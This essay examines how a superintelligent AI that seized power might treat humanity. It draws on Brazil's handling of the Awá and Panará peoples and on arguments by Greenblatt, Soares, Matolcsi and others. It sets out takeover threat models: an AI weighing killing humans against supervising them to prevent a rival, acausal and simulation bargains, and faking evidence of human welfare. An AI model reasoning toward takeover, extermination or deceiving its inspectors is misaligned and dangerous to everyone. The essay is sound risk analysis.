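The point about resistance depends on how complete the takeover is. Greenblatt's argument about industrial expansion starts with an AI that already has effectively all power, and an AI that humans can still seriously threaten hasn't reached that stage. But the point does make the takeover look more dangerous than he allows, because an AI could meet desperate resistance before it was strong enough to ignore it.

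Levin also doubts that the AI would calculate at all. He says that when today's models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious persona, rather than coolly pursuing a goal. If a superintelligence were like that, how much it would lose by sparing humanity would have little effect on its behavior, which is a serious problem for every estimate that starts from what the AI would lose by delaying. Greenblatt includes mistakes and irrationality among his reasons why a small motive might fail, but gives all of those reasons together only 20%.

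Levin's figures cover the arrival of superintelligence in general, whether or not it takes over. He gives 29% to extinction or a few survivors in something like a zoo, 8% to an AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to its killing fewer than 1%. He also says that, given a takeover, about 89% of people would die on average. He doesn't show the calculation, but the number comes out if the first two groups are the takeovers and the second group loses half its people:

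(29 + 4)/(29 + 8) = 89%

If he got the figure that way, it leaves out any takeover in which the AI spares nearly everyone, which is the outcome that people who cite no-contact policies hope for. If 10 of the 63 points were takeovers of that kind, expected deaths would fall to 70%.

MacAskill is more hopeful than either of them. In the discussion under Hutchinson's post, he puts the chance that the human species survives past 2100, if AI disempowers it, at more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. His estimate covers not only hostile takeovers but also cases where most people are fairly content to lose control. Another commenter agreed with Levin about the shape of the distribution, and found a death rate below 5% or above 95% more believable than one of 35%. Christiano had put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

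### Which numbers are measured

Astronomers have measured Earth's size, its distance from the Sun and the Sun's output very precisely, so Yudkowsky's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is very reliable. The estimate of galaxies lost per year comes from the standard model of cosmology, whose main parameters are known to about 1%. Ord warns that some evidence counts against the model, and that the limits would need recalculating if the universe's expansion did not keep accelerating.

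The length of the delay is a guess about machines nobody has designed. If an AI is willing to give up a billionth, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five without changing the answer, because a year's delay uses up only a fifth of that. If it is willing to give up a trillionth, the answer depends on whether the delay is two days or three.

The probabilities are personal judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

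Greenblatt's estimates changed as he argued with commenters. In one reply he gave a roughly 50% chance that an AI would be kind enough by itself to want humans alive. In another he gave a 35% chance that it would care enough to use more than one part in ten billion of its resources on them, enough for about six months' delay, and a 75% chance that outsiders would give it sufficient incentive to do so. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to 35%.

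If those two sources of motive were independent, the chance that at least one is present would be 84%, close to his original 85%. He thinks they are correlated, which would lower that chance somewhat. But most of his optimism comes from the outsiders. If the AI's own caring, at 35%, were the only source, and a small motive still had a 20% chance of failing, the chance that humans survive the industrial expansion for this reason would fall from about 70% to 28%.

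## The Awá of Maranhão: outsiders who campaign for a people

Much of Greenblatt's hope for humanity rests on outside parties who would give an AI a reason to spare it. The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Maranhão, a state at the eastern edge of the Brazilian Amazon, have had outsiders of this kind. In 2014, after a two-year campaign led from London, the Brazilian government sent soldiers to clear loggers and ranchers off one of their reserves.

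### A reserve on paper

The Awá once lived in villages and grew crops. According to a Vanity Fair article reposted by Amazon Watch, Portuguese colonists enslaved them and infected them with smallpox, and in the nineteenth century they fled east and became nomads who could break camp in minutes. Some first met officials in 1973. In the following decade, a railway from the Carajás iron mine cut through their forest, and settlers followed. *Even Brazil's military may not be enough to protect an endangered Amazon* (The Tico Times, 2015) reports that there were about 450 Awá, roughly 100 of whom still avoided all contact.

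The government declared the Awá reserve in 1992 but didn't issue the final decree until 2005. The reserve covers nearly 1,200 square kilometres, and loggers and settlers eventually cleared about a third of it. The noise of their trucks and chainsaws drove away the game. The chief of Juriti, a village of Awá who had come out of isolation, told reporters that his family had gone hungry.

Judges took the Awá's side early. In 2009 a federal judge in the state capital called the situation "a real genocide" and ordered the invaders out, but another court overturned the order. In 2011 a second judge ruled that the government had to evict the loggers. Only the Ministry of Justice could start the eviction, and it didn't. The Vanity Fair article gives some reasons: the operation might turn violent, rich ranchers had powerful friends in Congress, and many of the invaders were landless poor people whom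 the governing Workers' Party had promised to help.

### How pressure led to an eviction

Survival International launched its campaign in April 2012, with the actor Colin Firth as its public face, and concentrated on the justice minister. Supporters sent him more than 57,000 messages, and people in 38 countries photographed the campaign's logo in front of famous landmarks, according to Scoop's *Campaign victory saves Earth’s most threatened tribe*. Survival International also approached the photographer Sebastião Salgado, who took a Vanity Fair writer to Juriti. "We just want to be Awá," an Awá man named Piraí told the visitors.

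Survival International and CIMI, a Brazilian organisation that had worked with the Awá for decades, also petitioned the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which then demanded answers from the government.

In December 2013 a federal court again ordered the reserve cleared. The army arrived in January and gave the occupants 40 days to leave, according to O Eco's *Começa desocupação das terras dos índios Awá, no Maranhão*. About 1,200 people were living there illegally. They held no title to the land, so they would get no compensation, though FUNAI said small farmers would receive plots elsewhere. More than 200 soldiers, police and officials removed 427 families and flattened their buildings. In April, the judge and the public prosecutor gave the Awá a document confirming that all the invaders had gone.

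Survival International's director said in *Campaign triumphs as loggers expelled from territory of Earth's most threatened tribe* (2014) that the operation would never have happened without the campaign. The release adds that unnamed official sources had confirmed that international pressure was the cause. A campaign group has an obvious interest in saying so. The courts also deserve some credit, since a ministry would find it hard to evict 1,200 people without a court order. But the ministry had done nothing about the 2011 ruling for more than two years. Most likely, the judges gave the government a duty to act and the campaign made further delay embarrassing.

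Each of the 57,000 messages took very little effort. If each took a minute to send, the total was 950 hours, or about half a year's work for one employee. That effort is close to the slight caring that Christiano described, and it helped get an army deployed. The messages worked because the minister belonged to a government that had to answer to voters, courts and other states.

### After the soldiers left

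In 2015 an Awá hunter told the Washington Post, in an article The Tico Times reprinted, that game was coming closer again. But only half a dozen FUNAI employees were now guarding the whole reserve, in a district where a gunman could be hired for $100 or less. Cattle were grazing in the reserve again, and a shopkeeper in a nearby town said that at least 30 townspeople were logging there. Brazil's environment agency expelled loggers from reserves in the state twice that year, and they came back both times.

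In 2026 Survival International still held up the operation as a model. It told reporters that protecting the Awá is "straightforward" because the government only has to expel the intruders and then monitor the area to keep them out (Discover Magazine, 2026). A campaign can win an expulsion, which has a date and a minister who can take the credit, but monitoring has to continue for decades after the celebrities have stopped campaigning.

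### The Forest Guardians

In Arariboia, another reserve in Maranhão, Indigenous volunteers do most of the work of protecting the forest. The reserve belongs mainly to the Guajajara, a much larger people than the Awá, but National Geographic estimates that 60 to 80 uncontacted Awá live in its core. Some Guajajara formed the Forest Guardians, who patrol the forest and drive out loggers because the state does not. Wallace (2019), in *Death stalks the Amazon as tribes and their defenders come under attack*, counted 120 Guardians.

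In November 2019 intruders shot and killed Paulo Paulino Guajajara and wounded another Guardian. Survival International says six have been killed for this work, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did uncontacted Awá tribe members visit an outpost in Brazil?*. In a statement that Popular Science quotes, the Guardians say they have protected the Awá "even at the cost of losing warriors in battle".

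The Guajajara also have their own reasons to fight, since logging ruins their hunting as it does the Awá's. But not all of them have taken the same side. Piraí complained to the Vanity Fair writer that some were selling their timber to white buyers for money and motorcycles. The Guardians will accept risks that no one in London would, partly because the forest is their home too. An AI that wanted Earth left intact for its own purposes might likewise defend humans more reliably than one that only felt sorry for them.

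### The encounter of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, about 20 uncontacted Awá (some reports say about 15), including children, came to a FUNAI post near the Guajajara village of Tawari in Arariboia. They wanted yams. Guajajara residents gave them some, filmed the meeting and watched them go back into the forest. The visitors tried to talk, but neither side understood the other's language, according to Superinteressante's *O que sabemos sobre o contato de indígenas awás isolados na Amazônia*.

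FUNAI said its priority was to protect the Awá's lives, health and autonomy, including their right to decide how they relate to other people. *Indígenas isolados se aproximam de aldeia e governo fica em alerta* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the authorities also opened an emergency coordination centre and sent for health workers. FUNAI added that a brief meeting does not mean the Awá have decided to give up their isolation.

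Survival International called the visit a troubling sign that invaders were endangering self-sufficient people, and asked the government to pay for better protection. It acknowledged it could not say why the Awá had come, according to IBTimes UK's *'Troubling' Sign as Isolated Awá Seek Yams in Rare Contact* (2026). The Guardians had asked Survival International to publish the pictures.

COAPIMA, which represents Maranhão's Indigenous organisations, passed on villagers' reports that the children and old people in particular looked very thin, and warned that unplanned contact could spread disease. The chiefs and residents of Arariboia had the reserve closed to outside institutions, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Indígenas isolados há décadas aparecem em aldeia no MA* (2026).

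The Awá appeared again the next day, and by 20 November some were still dealing with the Guajajara while FUNAI and health staff worked nearby, according to Metrotoday's *Gli Awá chiedono cibo, il Brasile attiva la protezione sanitaria* (2026). No doctor has publicly diagnosed malnutrition. Marina Magalhães, a linguist who has studied the Awá language for 25 years, thinks they were probably seeking contact as a last resort, because deforestation and invaders had left them short of food and water. She told reporters that such a large group had never come out voluntarily before, but that nobody could yet confirm the motive, according to Veja's *O raro aparecimento dos indígenas Awá-Guajá que preocupa autoridades*. Caraota Digital's *Estas son las imágenes que sorprendieron en redes sociales en Brasil* (2026) notes that Awá families in the region had met outsiders before, most recently in the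 1990s.

An earlier case gives Magalhães's guess some support. Estado de Minas' *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato* (2026) describes two sisters, Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa. Loggers had surrounded them, and settled Awá persuaded them to leave the forest. They caught flu and tuberculosis, and a helicopter took the sisters to hospital. After recovering, the sisters went back into the forest, covering their footprints so no one could follow. Jakarewyj died there some months later, and Amakaria returned to the village alone. Irahoa had stayed behind, and he later described how frightened they had been, an account outsiders have only because he was no longer uncontacted.

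### What the campaigners had that the Awá lacked

Although the Awá at Tawari could ask for yams, they could not ask a minister to remove the loggers, and they may not know that ministers exist. As in Ecuador, their protection depended on people inside the stronger society who cared about them and could use votes, money, lawyers and the press. Survival International describes its supporters similarly, as citizens, voters and consumers who can pressure governments and companies.

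Humans could tell a superintelligence what they want in any language, so they would not be silent in this way, but they would lack influence. So a counterpart to the campaigners has to be someone who cares what happens to humans and has something that the AI in power wants or fears to lose.

Humans fit that description for now. Before a takeover, they own the data centres, write the laws and decide which AIs to build. They can campaign as Survival International did, and this requires no kindness from any AI, because the pressure falls on companies and governments run by people. Campaigning would stop working after a takeover. Only what humans had already put in place could then help them, such as a motive they had trained into the AIs or a promise they had obtained from them. An AI that cared nothing for humans or for keeping its word would break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so.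 Even on the Awá reserve, where the state that had evicted the ranchers was still in power, the cattle were back within two years.

### AIs that care more than others

After a takeover by many AIs, those that cared about humans could campaign among the rest, but they would probably have to offer more than arguments. Campaigners could embarrass a Brazilian minister into acting because some of the people whose opinion mattered to him already cared a little about the Awá. Embarrassment wouldn't work on an AI with no such audience, but the AI could still accept something small in return for its cooperation, like the indifferent AIs in the agreement modelled on North Sentinel.

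Suppose that the AIs that care hold 1% of all resources between them and will each spend a millionth of their share on humans. Together they can offer

0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

or one part in a hundred million of the total. By Ord's figures, a year's delay to protect Earth would lose about a fifth of a billionth of what the AIs could reach, so the caring minority could pay for that year some 55 times over. The sum assumes patient AIs that can make binding deals. In an industrial race a year would be worth far more to them.

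This counterpart requires only a few partly kind AIs, but they must want to leave humans alone. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI with many small motives might also want to use Earth in other ways, such as filling it with new forms of life or maximising its economy. Greenblatt replied that such an AI could still keep humans alive with few resources. But then the humans would not be left alone, and AIs with such plans might outbid the ones that wanted no contact, just as the ranchers in Maranhão had lobbyists of their own.

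### Payment from parties far away

Even if no AI on Earth cared about humans, aliens might. In the notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt mentions that an AI might eventually meet such aliens as it spread through space. If they would give it something in return for keeping humans alive, an AI that expected to meet them would have a reason to keep some alive, even though the trade would happen much later.

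He also mentions acausal trade, in which two sides never meet or communicate. Each works out what the other wants and how it makes decisions, then acts on the bargain they would have struck. For example, an AI might want paperclips, while a civilisation so distant that not even light can pass between them wants humans to survive. The civilisation reasons that AIs of this sort will spare humans if and only if they predict that civilisations like itself make paperclips in return, so it makes some. The AI reasons the same way about the civilisation and spares the humans, so each gets something it wants in a place it can never reach.

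The outsiders who offer the AI something in return for sparing humanity might even be human. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches that cannot communicate, and in some branches people may have succeeded in aligning their AI. Of the possible outsiders, only these people would have the same motive as Brazil's field agents, because the victims would be fellow humans.

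Acausal trade can work with an AI that isn't kind, but it requires someone kind and powerful to exist elsewhere and the AI to make decisions in a particular way. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would take the paperclips it was due and kill the humans, since killing them could not change what a distant civilisation had done. Under other decision theories, an agent's choice matters because a good enough predictor has already taken it into account. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, and nobody knows which a superintelligence would use. The AI would also have to care about paperclips it could never see.

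Even an AI willing to trade for human survival might find no one to trade with. Greenblatt grants that nearly all distant parties may have better uses for their resources than rescuing humans in this branch, though he thinks a tiny fraction of them could be enough. Others might want something different done to humans. He also says someone might arrange for people to be harmed in order to extort a third party, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

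### Matolcsi's simulation argument

David Matolcsi set out a scheme that avoids the problem of decision theory in a 2024 LessWrong post, "You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life". The idea was not new. Rolf Nelson had suggested it in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version in his book *Superintelligence*. In outline it runs:

1. Humanity has some chance of building an aligned superintelligence. If it does, people will later have enormous computing power.
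2. They use some of it to simulate worlds in which an unaligned AI has just taken over.
3. If a simulated AI leaves its humans alive and well, the people outside reward it with some of whatever it wants, in their own universe.
4. An AI that really has just taken over cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations.
5. Sparing humanity loses it almost nothing if its world is real, and earns a reward if its world is simulated. So it spares them.

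Such an AI can count only the effects it causes and still cooperate, because for all it knows its choice will directly cause the reward. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in a simulation, *R* the reward and *c* what it would lose by sparing a real Earth, both measured as shares of a reachable universe. It cooperates if

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If *c* is the fifth of a billionth that a year's delay would lose, and *p* is 1%, the reward only has to exceed about two parts in a hundred million. The people giving it could easily spare that much.

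Soares objected in the comments that the simulations achieve much less than they seem to. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, does not care which of its copies it is. It considers how many paperclips would exist in total if all its copies spared humans, and running more simulations does not give the simulators any more metal to offer. For such an AI, the scheme reduces to acausal trade with the humans who survived. An AI that cared about its own experiences might be easier to persuade, but Soares thought a sensible one would treat the plan as a threat and ignore it. That seems less certain because the plan offers a reward, although the simulators would presumably switch off any AI that refused it.

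His other objection concerns how many survivors there are to pay. If humanity fails at alignment in this branch, it has probably failed for reasons that apply in most of the others, such as a hard technical problem and reckless companies. Suppose that for every branch where humans succeed there are a million where they fail. To buy a year's delay in all of them, the successful branch would have to give up

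1,000,000 × 1/5,500,000,000 = 0.018%

of everything it could reach. That is affordable, though a civilisation might balk at it. If the failures outnumber the successes by more than 5.5 billion to one, even everything the survivors own would not be enough. People in the discussion suggested widening the pool to include aliens who would insure one another against such disasters. Soares expected the premiums to be high, because many of the aliens would fail at alignment too.

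Matolcsi's argument is strong if humanity has a reasonable chance of success, and it does not require the AI that takes over to care about humans. The survivors, however, would have to want to rescue strangers they could never meet, because a promise made today to run the simulations would not bind them. By Greenblatt's figures, keeping people as computer emulations might take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve Earth, so survivors with many branches to save might well choose emulation.

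## The Panará: a weak people that later took the state to court

The Awá still need other people to deal with the government for them. The Panará, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, sued the Brazilian state less than 22 years after their first peaceful contact with it, and won. A strong party that expected such a recovery might treat the weak better from the start, or it might make sure they never recovered.

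### Contact, collapse and exile

The Panará lived around the Peixoto de Azevedo river in northern Mato Grosso and fled from outsiders or fought them. Newspapers called them giants because the neighbouring Kayapó had captured a Panará boy who grew to 2.03 metres. *O descaso induzido* (Lima and Bechelany, 2017) gives their average height as an ordinary 1.67 metres.

In the early 1970s the military government was building a road from Cuiabá to the Amazon port of Santarém, through Panará land. It sent a contact team led by the brothers Orlando and Cláudio Villas-Bôas ahead of the road crews. *Quando o réu é o Estado* (Rocha, 2024) describes how, whenever outsiders came near, the Panará burned their villages and gardens and moved deeper into the forest, which left them short of food. On 4 February 1973 a group of them finally met the team. The road opened to traffic that December.

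Influenza, malaria and diarrhoea killed most of the Panará within two years. Fiorello Parise, the FUNAI agent in charge from 1974, counted 110 to 115 survivors at the end of 1973 and 82 a year later. Akã, a Panará leader, remembered that people were too weak to bury the dead, and that vultures ate the bodies. By the end of 1975, 69 people were left.

Estimates of the Panará population before contact range from 210 to 600. In November 1994, four Panará and the anthropologist Stephan Schwartzman spent five days listing the dead and named 176. With the 69 survivors, that makes 245 people, of whom about 72% died. The share would be higher if whole families died and left nobody to remember them. Some Panará say that something exploded above a village shortly before people fell ill. No official document mentions this, and Rocha thinks it needs investigating.

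In January 1975 the air force flew 79 Panará to the Xingu Indigenous Park, about 250 kilometres away. A 1973 law allowed such removals only by presidential decree and only if there was no alternative. Parise said there was an alternative, because the Panará had already begun to move away from the road. The general who ran FUNAI ordered the flights anyway, and later confirmed in a documentary that he had ignored the law. The Panará seem to have thought they were going on a visit. FUNAI then reopened 400,000 hectares that the state had closed to outsiders for the Panará, and gold miners, ranchers and land companies moved in.

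Officials first settled the Panará beside the Kaiabi, where they went hungry, and then in a village of the Kayapó, whose gunmen had killed 26 Panará in 1967. The Panará moved their village eight times within the park, trying to get closer to home.

### The return and the lawsuit

In 1991 some Panará went back to look at their old land. Miners and ranchers had "eaten" most of it, as Akã put it, but from the air the Panará saw untouched forest around the headwaters of the Iriri river. Akã decided that the government should also pay for what it had let others destroy.

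Twelve Panará men went ahead in 1994 and used weapons to drive out the few intruders. In 1996 FUNAI recognised about 495,000 hectares as Panará land, roughly an eighth of what the Panará had once occupied. Nearly all of the Panará had returned by 1997. There were 183 Panará in the mid-1990s, and there are more than 700 now.

The Panará's lawyers filed the claim for damages in December 1994. FUNAI replied that it had given proper care to a people already defeated in its own territory, and blamed truck drivers, settlers and miners for the deaths. In October 1997 a federal judge found the agency and the national government jointly liable. He thought they had meant no harm and had taken some precautions, but not vigorous ones. He awarded 4,000 times the monthly minimum wage for the suffering, plus a pension of two minimum wages a month for each death that FUNAI had recorded.

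In 2000 an appeal court kept the lump sum and struck out the pension, partly because the Panará had no profit-making work. The pension was the larger part of the award by far. For 100 deaths and 30 years each it would have come to

100 × 30 × 12 × 2 = 72,000 minimum wages

or 18 times what the court left. The lump sum was worth $335,500, according to the news report *Brazil Indians win settlement after road reduces tribe*, which is about $1,900 for each of the 176 people on the list. The Panará's lawyers could have fought for more. One of them told Rocha that they preferred to persuade the government's side not to appeal, so that the survivors would be paid while they were still alive. The money, by then 1.26 million reais, arrived in July 2003 and ran out in less than ten years.

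### How the gap narrowed

The Panará never came close to matching Brazil's army. They had lacked immunity, modern tools and access to courts, all of which people can acquire within a generation. In blood tests from 1980, none of the Panará examined had antibodies to influenza strains that circulated up to 1967, but 55% had antibodies to later strains, up to 1980. In the park they learned to use shotguns and canoes, began to elect chiefs and found allies among anthropologists and lawyers.

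The Panará won largely because Brazil had changed. They could not have won in 1975, however much they had known about the law. The dictatorship ended in 1985, and the 1988 constitution let Indigenous communities sue in their own name. A new group of lawyers, the Núcleo de Direitos Indígenas, looked for cases that would lead courts to enforce those rights, and took up the Panará's partly because it was so well documented.

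The Tapayuna, another people of Mato Grosso, show how easily the Panará's case could have gone differently. In the 1950s a rubber boss had them poisoned with arsenic in sugar. In 1968 a journalist on FUNAI's first expedition gave them influenza, and their population fell from about 400 to 41 known survivors. FUNAI moved the survivors to the Xingu park in 1970, and six years later the government abolished their reserve on the grounds that nobody lived there. They now number about 200 and want land and damages, as the Panará did. But for decades the press gave them less attention than it gave the Panará, and outsiders have occupied their entire old reserve, leaving no vacant public land in it.

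Humanity would find it harder to catch up with a superintelligence than the Panará did with the state. A Panará child can study law because she has the same kind of brain as a judge. Humans could not learn to think thousands of times faster, and an AI could keep improving while they tried. Brain implants or computer emulation might let some people catch up, but after a takeover people would need the AI's permission to use these technologies.

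### Whether the prospect of a reckoning restrains anyone

Suppose that a government expects to gain *b* by overrunning a people. With probability *q* that people will recover and win damages *D* after *T* years, and the government counts each year as worth *δ* times the year before. The prospect of the lawsuit deters it only if

*qδ*^*T* *D* > *b*

In the Panará's case nearly every term was too small. The payment came 28 years after the removal, so at a *δ* of 0.95 it would have counted in 1975 for less than a quarter of its size. Hardly anyone would have put *q* above zero, since no Brazilian court had ever made such an award. *D* was also tiny. According to a municipal history cited by Rocha, the area around Peixoto de Azevedo produced more than 1,000 kilograms of gold a month for years. At $300 to $400 an ounce, typical prices for the 1980s, one day's gold was worth about as much as the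 whole award, and the miners and land companies paid the Panará nothing.

The timing is also evidence against deterrence. Brazil stopped seeking contact in 1987, seven years before the Panará sued, so fear of damages can't explain its restraint. In 1975, officials ignored a law that already prohibited what they were doing. Rocha also traces one business group that had owned the ranch from which the air force removed a Xavante community in 1966. The group later sold the ranch and founded a town on the site of a major Panará village. Nobody had made it pay for the earlier removal, and the prospect of paying for another evidently did not deter it.

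The ruling may have done more to restrain people afterwards. The Panará's lawyer said in 2000 that it let other peoples who felt violated by the state claim their rights. Public prosecutors quoted it in 2015 when they sued over the treatment of the Krenak people under the dictatorship. In 2016 they asked for roughly 130 million reais for the Xavante, about a hundred times what the Panará received, and this time they also sued families who had owned the ranch. The Xavante had not won the money by 2024, but claims this large might make a ministry or a company more cautious.

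The Panará believe that the judgment protects them from the same thing happening again. Rocha is less sure, because the government has been planning a 933-kilometre railway alongside the same road without consulting them. So far, the evidence mostly shows that the Panará could win compensation, and it is only possible that the judgment will also restrain the government.

An AI that could keep humans weak would have even less reason to fear that they would later hold it to account. If it did fear this, the obvious precaution would be to stop them from recovering.

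### Expecting to meet someone stronger

An AI might have more to fear from another AI than from humans. It may expect to build a successor more capable than itself, or to meet an older alien civilisation as it spreads through space, and in either case it would be the weaker party. It might therefore want a general rule that the strong spare the weak, and start by sparing humans.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) calls this "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. An AI that treats humans well can hope for similar treatment from its successor, which can hope for the same from its own, and so on. Van Belle lists it among eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold, and rates his confidence in it as high. He says that the ratings are subjective and that there is no empirical evidence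 for any of the eight principles.

Some of the other principles lead to different conclusions. He has high confidence that an AI would put its own needs above those of less sentient beings, and low confidence that it would feel any special duty to its creators. He also has high confidence in an insurance principle, by which an AI would preserve humans because it might be unable to reproduce some of their experiences. That would be a reason to keep a few people, perhaps under observation, rather than leave all of them alone.

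In 1967 the Kayapó were in roughly the position that recurprocity describes. They had guns and the Panará did not, while Brazil was far stronger than either. The Kayapó attacked the Panará anyway. Eight years later Brazilian officials lodged the survivors in a Kayapó village, so the officials do not seem to have held the attack against the Kayapó. The Kayapó eventually compensated the Panará, but Brazil had nothing to do with it.

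This is only one case, but it raises a relevant problem. The rule works only if the stronger party looks at how the weaker one has behaved and rewards restraint. A successor AI might do so because it expects a successor of its own. But a party that is confident nobody stronger will ever come along has no selfish reason to follow the rule. The party just below it can work this out and stops following the rule too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker party in turn, down to the AI that is deciding what to do about humans. Uncertainty can prevent this, since in a large enough universe no party may ever be sure it is the strongest.

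Sparing humans might require so little that even a weak hope of reward would be enough. Let *m* be the chance that the AI meets a stronger party, *g* the chance that such a party favours those who spared the weak, and *w* the chance that it favours those who did not. If everything the AI owns is at stake, and sparing humans takes a share *c* of that, then sparing them is worthwhile when

*m*(*g* − *w*) > *c*

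If *m* is 1% and *c*, the loss from a year's delay, is a fifth of a billionth, *g* has to exceed *w* by only about two in a hundred million. But nobody can estimate *w*. A stronger party might take restraint as a sign of a trustworthy neighbour, or it might prefer to deal with ruthless and predictable ones. If the AI has no idea which is more likely, the difference between *g* and *w* could be zero or negative.

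An AI would presumably help design its successor and could try to give it the right goals directly. That seems a surer way to be spared than being kind to humans and hoping the successor notices. Aliens would be harder to influence, but they might be able to inspect the AI's code and ignore its record with humans. If they relied on that record, they would have to check from a great distance how humans were doing, and the AI could satisfy them with a small, well-kept population or faked evidence.

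Recurprocity could also be a sincere moral conviction that doesn't depend on any reward. The objections about unravelling and inspection would then no longer apply, but it would also give no reason to expect restraint from an AI with no concern for others. It would be another way of caring about the weak, and how an AI would come to have it would still need explaining. Humans endorse something close to it in the Golden Rule and still slaughter animals by the billion, so a superintelligence that held this conviction could still treat humans as badly as humans treat weaker species.

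### The weak party that could build a rival

The Sentinelese cannot build a navy, but humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gives the risk of a second superintelligence as a reason why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. Humans might have no chance against the first AI by themselves, but a second one could be a real opponent. Soares thinks it would be easier to take humans apart for materials than to monitor them all well enough to catch every attempt to build one, especially as they would be trying to evade the monitoring.

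Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in 1995 that two sides may fail to reach a peaceful settlement when power is about to shift between them, because the rising side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain later. The side that is ahead may then prefer to attack before it loses its advantage. Humans could sincerely promise never to build a rival AI, but they could not bind their grandchildren, or one determined laboratory, to that promise.

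So the reversibility that helped the Panará could be fatal to humanity. Brazil stood to lose only some land and 1.26 million reais from their recovery, while an AI could lose everything to a rival. No state with a no-contact policy has faced a people that could bring it down, so none of these policies shows how a strong party would behave if leaving the weak alone put it in danger.

Soares's critics mostly dispute the claim that monitoring would be harder than killing. One person who replied to the essay argued that an AI civilisation could keep several superintelligent guards for each human, using little energy compared with human bodies. The guards could also run people's homes and local machinery. Guarding humans would not require special defences, since the AIs would already need the same ones everywhere else.

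The numbers support this in the long run. If the guards used ten times as much energy as the bodies they watched, at 100 watts each, eight billion people would need guards drawing

8,000,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 8 trillion watts

That is about two parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's output, far less than the trillionth of its resources that a slightly caring AI might give up. But it is also a large part of the power humanity uses today. An AI that had just taken over and still depended on Earth's power stations could hardly spare that much, and a rival would be most dangerous to it at that stage.

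The energy for the guards is not the only thing that matters, because guards can fail. Let *s* be the share of its resources that the AI spends on supervision, *r* the chance that humans build a rival anyway, and *L* the share it would then lose. Let *k* be what it would lose by killing everyone, and *f* the share it is willing to spend on keeping them alive. Leaving aside the cost of delay, it supervises them rather than killing them if

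*s* + *rL* < *k* + *f*

If a rival would take everything, *L* is 1. For an AI that would give up only a trillionth to spare humans, and could kill them at almost no loss to itself, *r* then has to be below about one in a trillion, which is a very demanding standard for any security system. Christiano thought that guarding against humans could bring the danger below one in a billion. If he meant the chance of losing everything, that would satisfy an AI willing to give up a billionth, but not this one. He probably meant something milder, since a late rival would start far behind and might at worst do some local damage.

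Soares's own view of how a takeover would go supports his critics here. He expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, so he doubts there would be long fights over resources. But if the lead is decisive, a second AI built by the defeated humans would not be much of a threat once the first had spread beyond Earth. The first AI can have a decisive lead and still have reason to fear a rival only if the dangerous period is short. It would have a strong motive to do something drastic during that period, but almost none afterwards.

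Killing people also carries risk. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects humans to fight back. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that the first AI to attempt extermination might be too weak to succeed. Such an AI would raise *k* by attacking, and might do better to disarm people than to kill them. It could seize the data centres and the few factories that make advanced chips, which would remove most of the danger and leave nearly everyone alive.

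Soares accepted some of this. He said that the essay covered only the most basic arguments about a completely indifferent AI, that he had not thought much about the details, and that he was not highly confident that humans would be denied some small future. His argument shows that indifference alone would be dangerous even to people who owned nothing the AI wanted, but not that an AI with a slight wish to keep them alive would decide that supervising them took too many resources.

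### Supervision and no-contact

FUNAI's field staff watch the edges of an isolated people's land to keep other people out, and India has never tried to limit what the Sentinelese may build. But an AI guarding against a rival would have to watch the humans themselves and stop them from doing some things they wanted to do.

How intrusive this would be depends on what hardware a superintelligence needs. If it needs an enormous data centre, the AI could monitor power stations and chip factories and ignore most of daily life. But someone in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts. If machines can become anywhere near as efficient, a dangerous computer might one day fit in a private house, and the AI would have to look inside houses or forbid computers altogether.

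Soares briefly considered a future in which humanity survives but remains confined to the solar system, "shackled forever to a low tech level". He thought it unlikely. The person he was arguing with replied that the AI could avoid imposing either restriction using few resources, which is probably true of a mature AI civilisation with enough guards. People could then have advanced technology and plenty of room, as long as a more capable being inspected everything they did with the technology.

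One commenter proposed a motive closer to the one behind no-contact policies. AIs trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally, and would leave humans alone because humans were already there. Such an AI would not need to be fond of people or have opinions about how they should live. But if a laboratory inside the boundary were building a rival AI, it would still have to decide what to do. It could trust the inhabitants, which would be rash, or cross the boundary and keep a presence there.

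The Panará lived under a mild version of the second arrangement. In the Xingu park, officials kept outsiders away, doctors treated the sick, and the population more than doubled. The Panará still regarded living there as exile and spent 22 years trying to leave.
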